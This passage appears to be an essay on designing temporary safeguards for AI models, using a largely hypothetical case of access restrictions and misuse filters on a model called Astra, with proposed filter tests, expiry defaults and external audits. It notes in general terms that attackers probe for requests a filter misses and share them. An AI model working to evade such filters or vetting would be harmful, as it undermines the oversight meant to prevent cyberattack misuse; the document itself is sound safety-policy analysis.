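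A safeguard can also pass from one model to the next without anyone deciding again whether to keep it. Engineers may copy the old monitoring rules and list of approved users because that is the easiest way to launch on time. The new model may be able to do things the old rules didn't anticipate, or may no longer need some of them. Requiring a new decision at each release would help, but NASA formally reviewed each shuttle flight beforehand, and the reviewers still relied on the precedent of the previous flight. A useful review would have to start from the new model's test results rather than the old model's lack of incidents.

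Some AI problems may have no permanent fix. If no filter can tell an attacker from a defender who asks the same question, K is effectively infinite, and a promise to remove the safeguard when the fix arrives means nothing in practice. The honest course would be to adopt the safeguard openly as a lasting arrangement and judge it as one.

Attackers also adapt to AI safeguards. Somebody trying to misuse a model can look for requests its filter misses and share them, so a safeguard that works on the day of release may become less effective even if staff carry it out perfectly. Fires don't adapt in this way, so old test results are less reliable for an AI safeguard than for a fire barrier. This is a reason to keep repeating the AI tests.

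Financial pressure can also end a safeguard early. A fire watch lets a reactor keep earning money, so its owner may be happy to continue the watch. Restricting access to an AI model turns away customers, so the developer may want to end the restriction early. It could develop a better filter to replace the restriction, but dropping the restriction without one would be faster and cheaper. The risk with this kind of safeguard is that the developer loosens it gradually, citing each group of users that causes no trouble as a reason to admit the next.

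### One access restriction in practice

OpenAI's limits on who can use Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities are open-ended. The example below uses hypothetical dates and targets to show what a better-designed temporary safeguard would require.

The restriction would need one named owner with the authority and budget to develop a replacement. This person shouldn't be responsible for Astra's sales, since each approved customer would then give them a reason to loosen the restriction. They also shouldn't be able to extend it alone. As with repair extensions at an airline, any second extension could need someone else's approval, here a board committee's.

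As an end condition, OpenAI could publish a test that a filter must pass before the company stops vetting users. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks. Suppose the target for the complete system were below 1%. If testers made 300 varied attempts and none succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend up to about 1%. The testers would need to know how the filter worked, because real attackers will learn this too. OpenAI would also have to limit how many genuine requests from defenders the filter could block, because a filter could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

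It is harder to choose what should happen if the restriction expires before OpenAI has made a decision. If the restriction began on 1 September 2026 and ran for six months, it would expire on 1 March 2027. Letting everyone in on that date would reward OpenAI for missing its own deadline. A safer default would be to stop admitting new users, then return to the original small group of testers 30 days later if OpenAI still had not decided. This default is meant to cost OpenAI money, but it would also take a useful tool away from people repairing security flaws. The 30 days would give them time to finish urgent work. Astra's successor would have no approved users until OpenAI made a new decision for that model.

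Someone outside OpenAI would have to check that the restriction works as described. They could examine a random sample of approved users, try to obtain access under a false identity, and repeat the filter test. Their register would need to include the number of approved users at each stage, as well as dates and reasons, because the restriction could formally remain in force even after the company had approved nearly everyone who applied.

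If several rounds of testing showed that no filter could meet the target, OpenAI could make the vetting permanent. It would then need enough staff to vet users for as long as it offered these abilities, and a way for rejected defenders to appeal.
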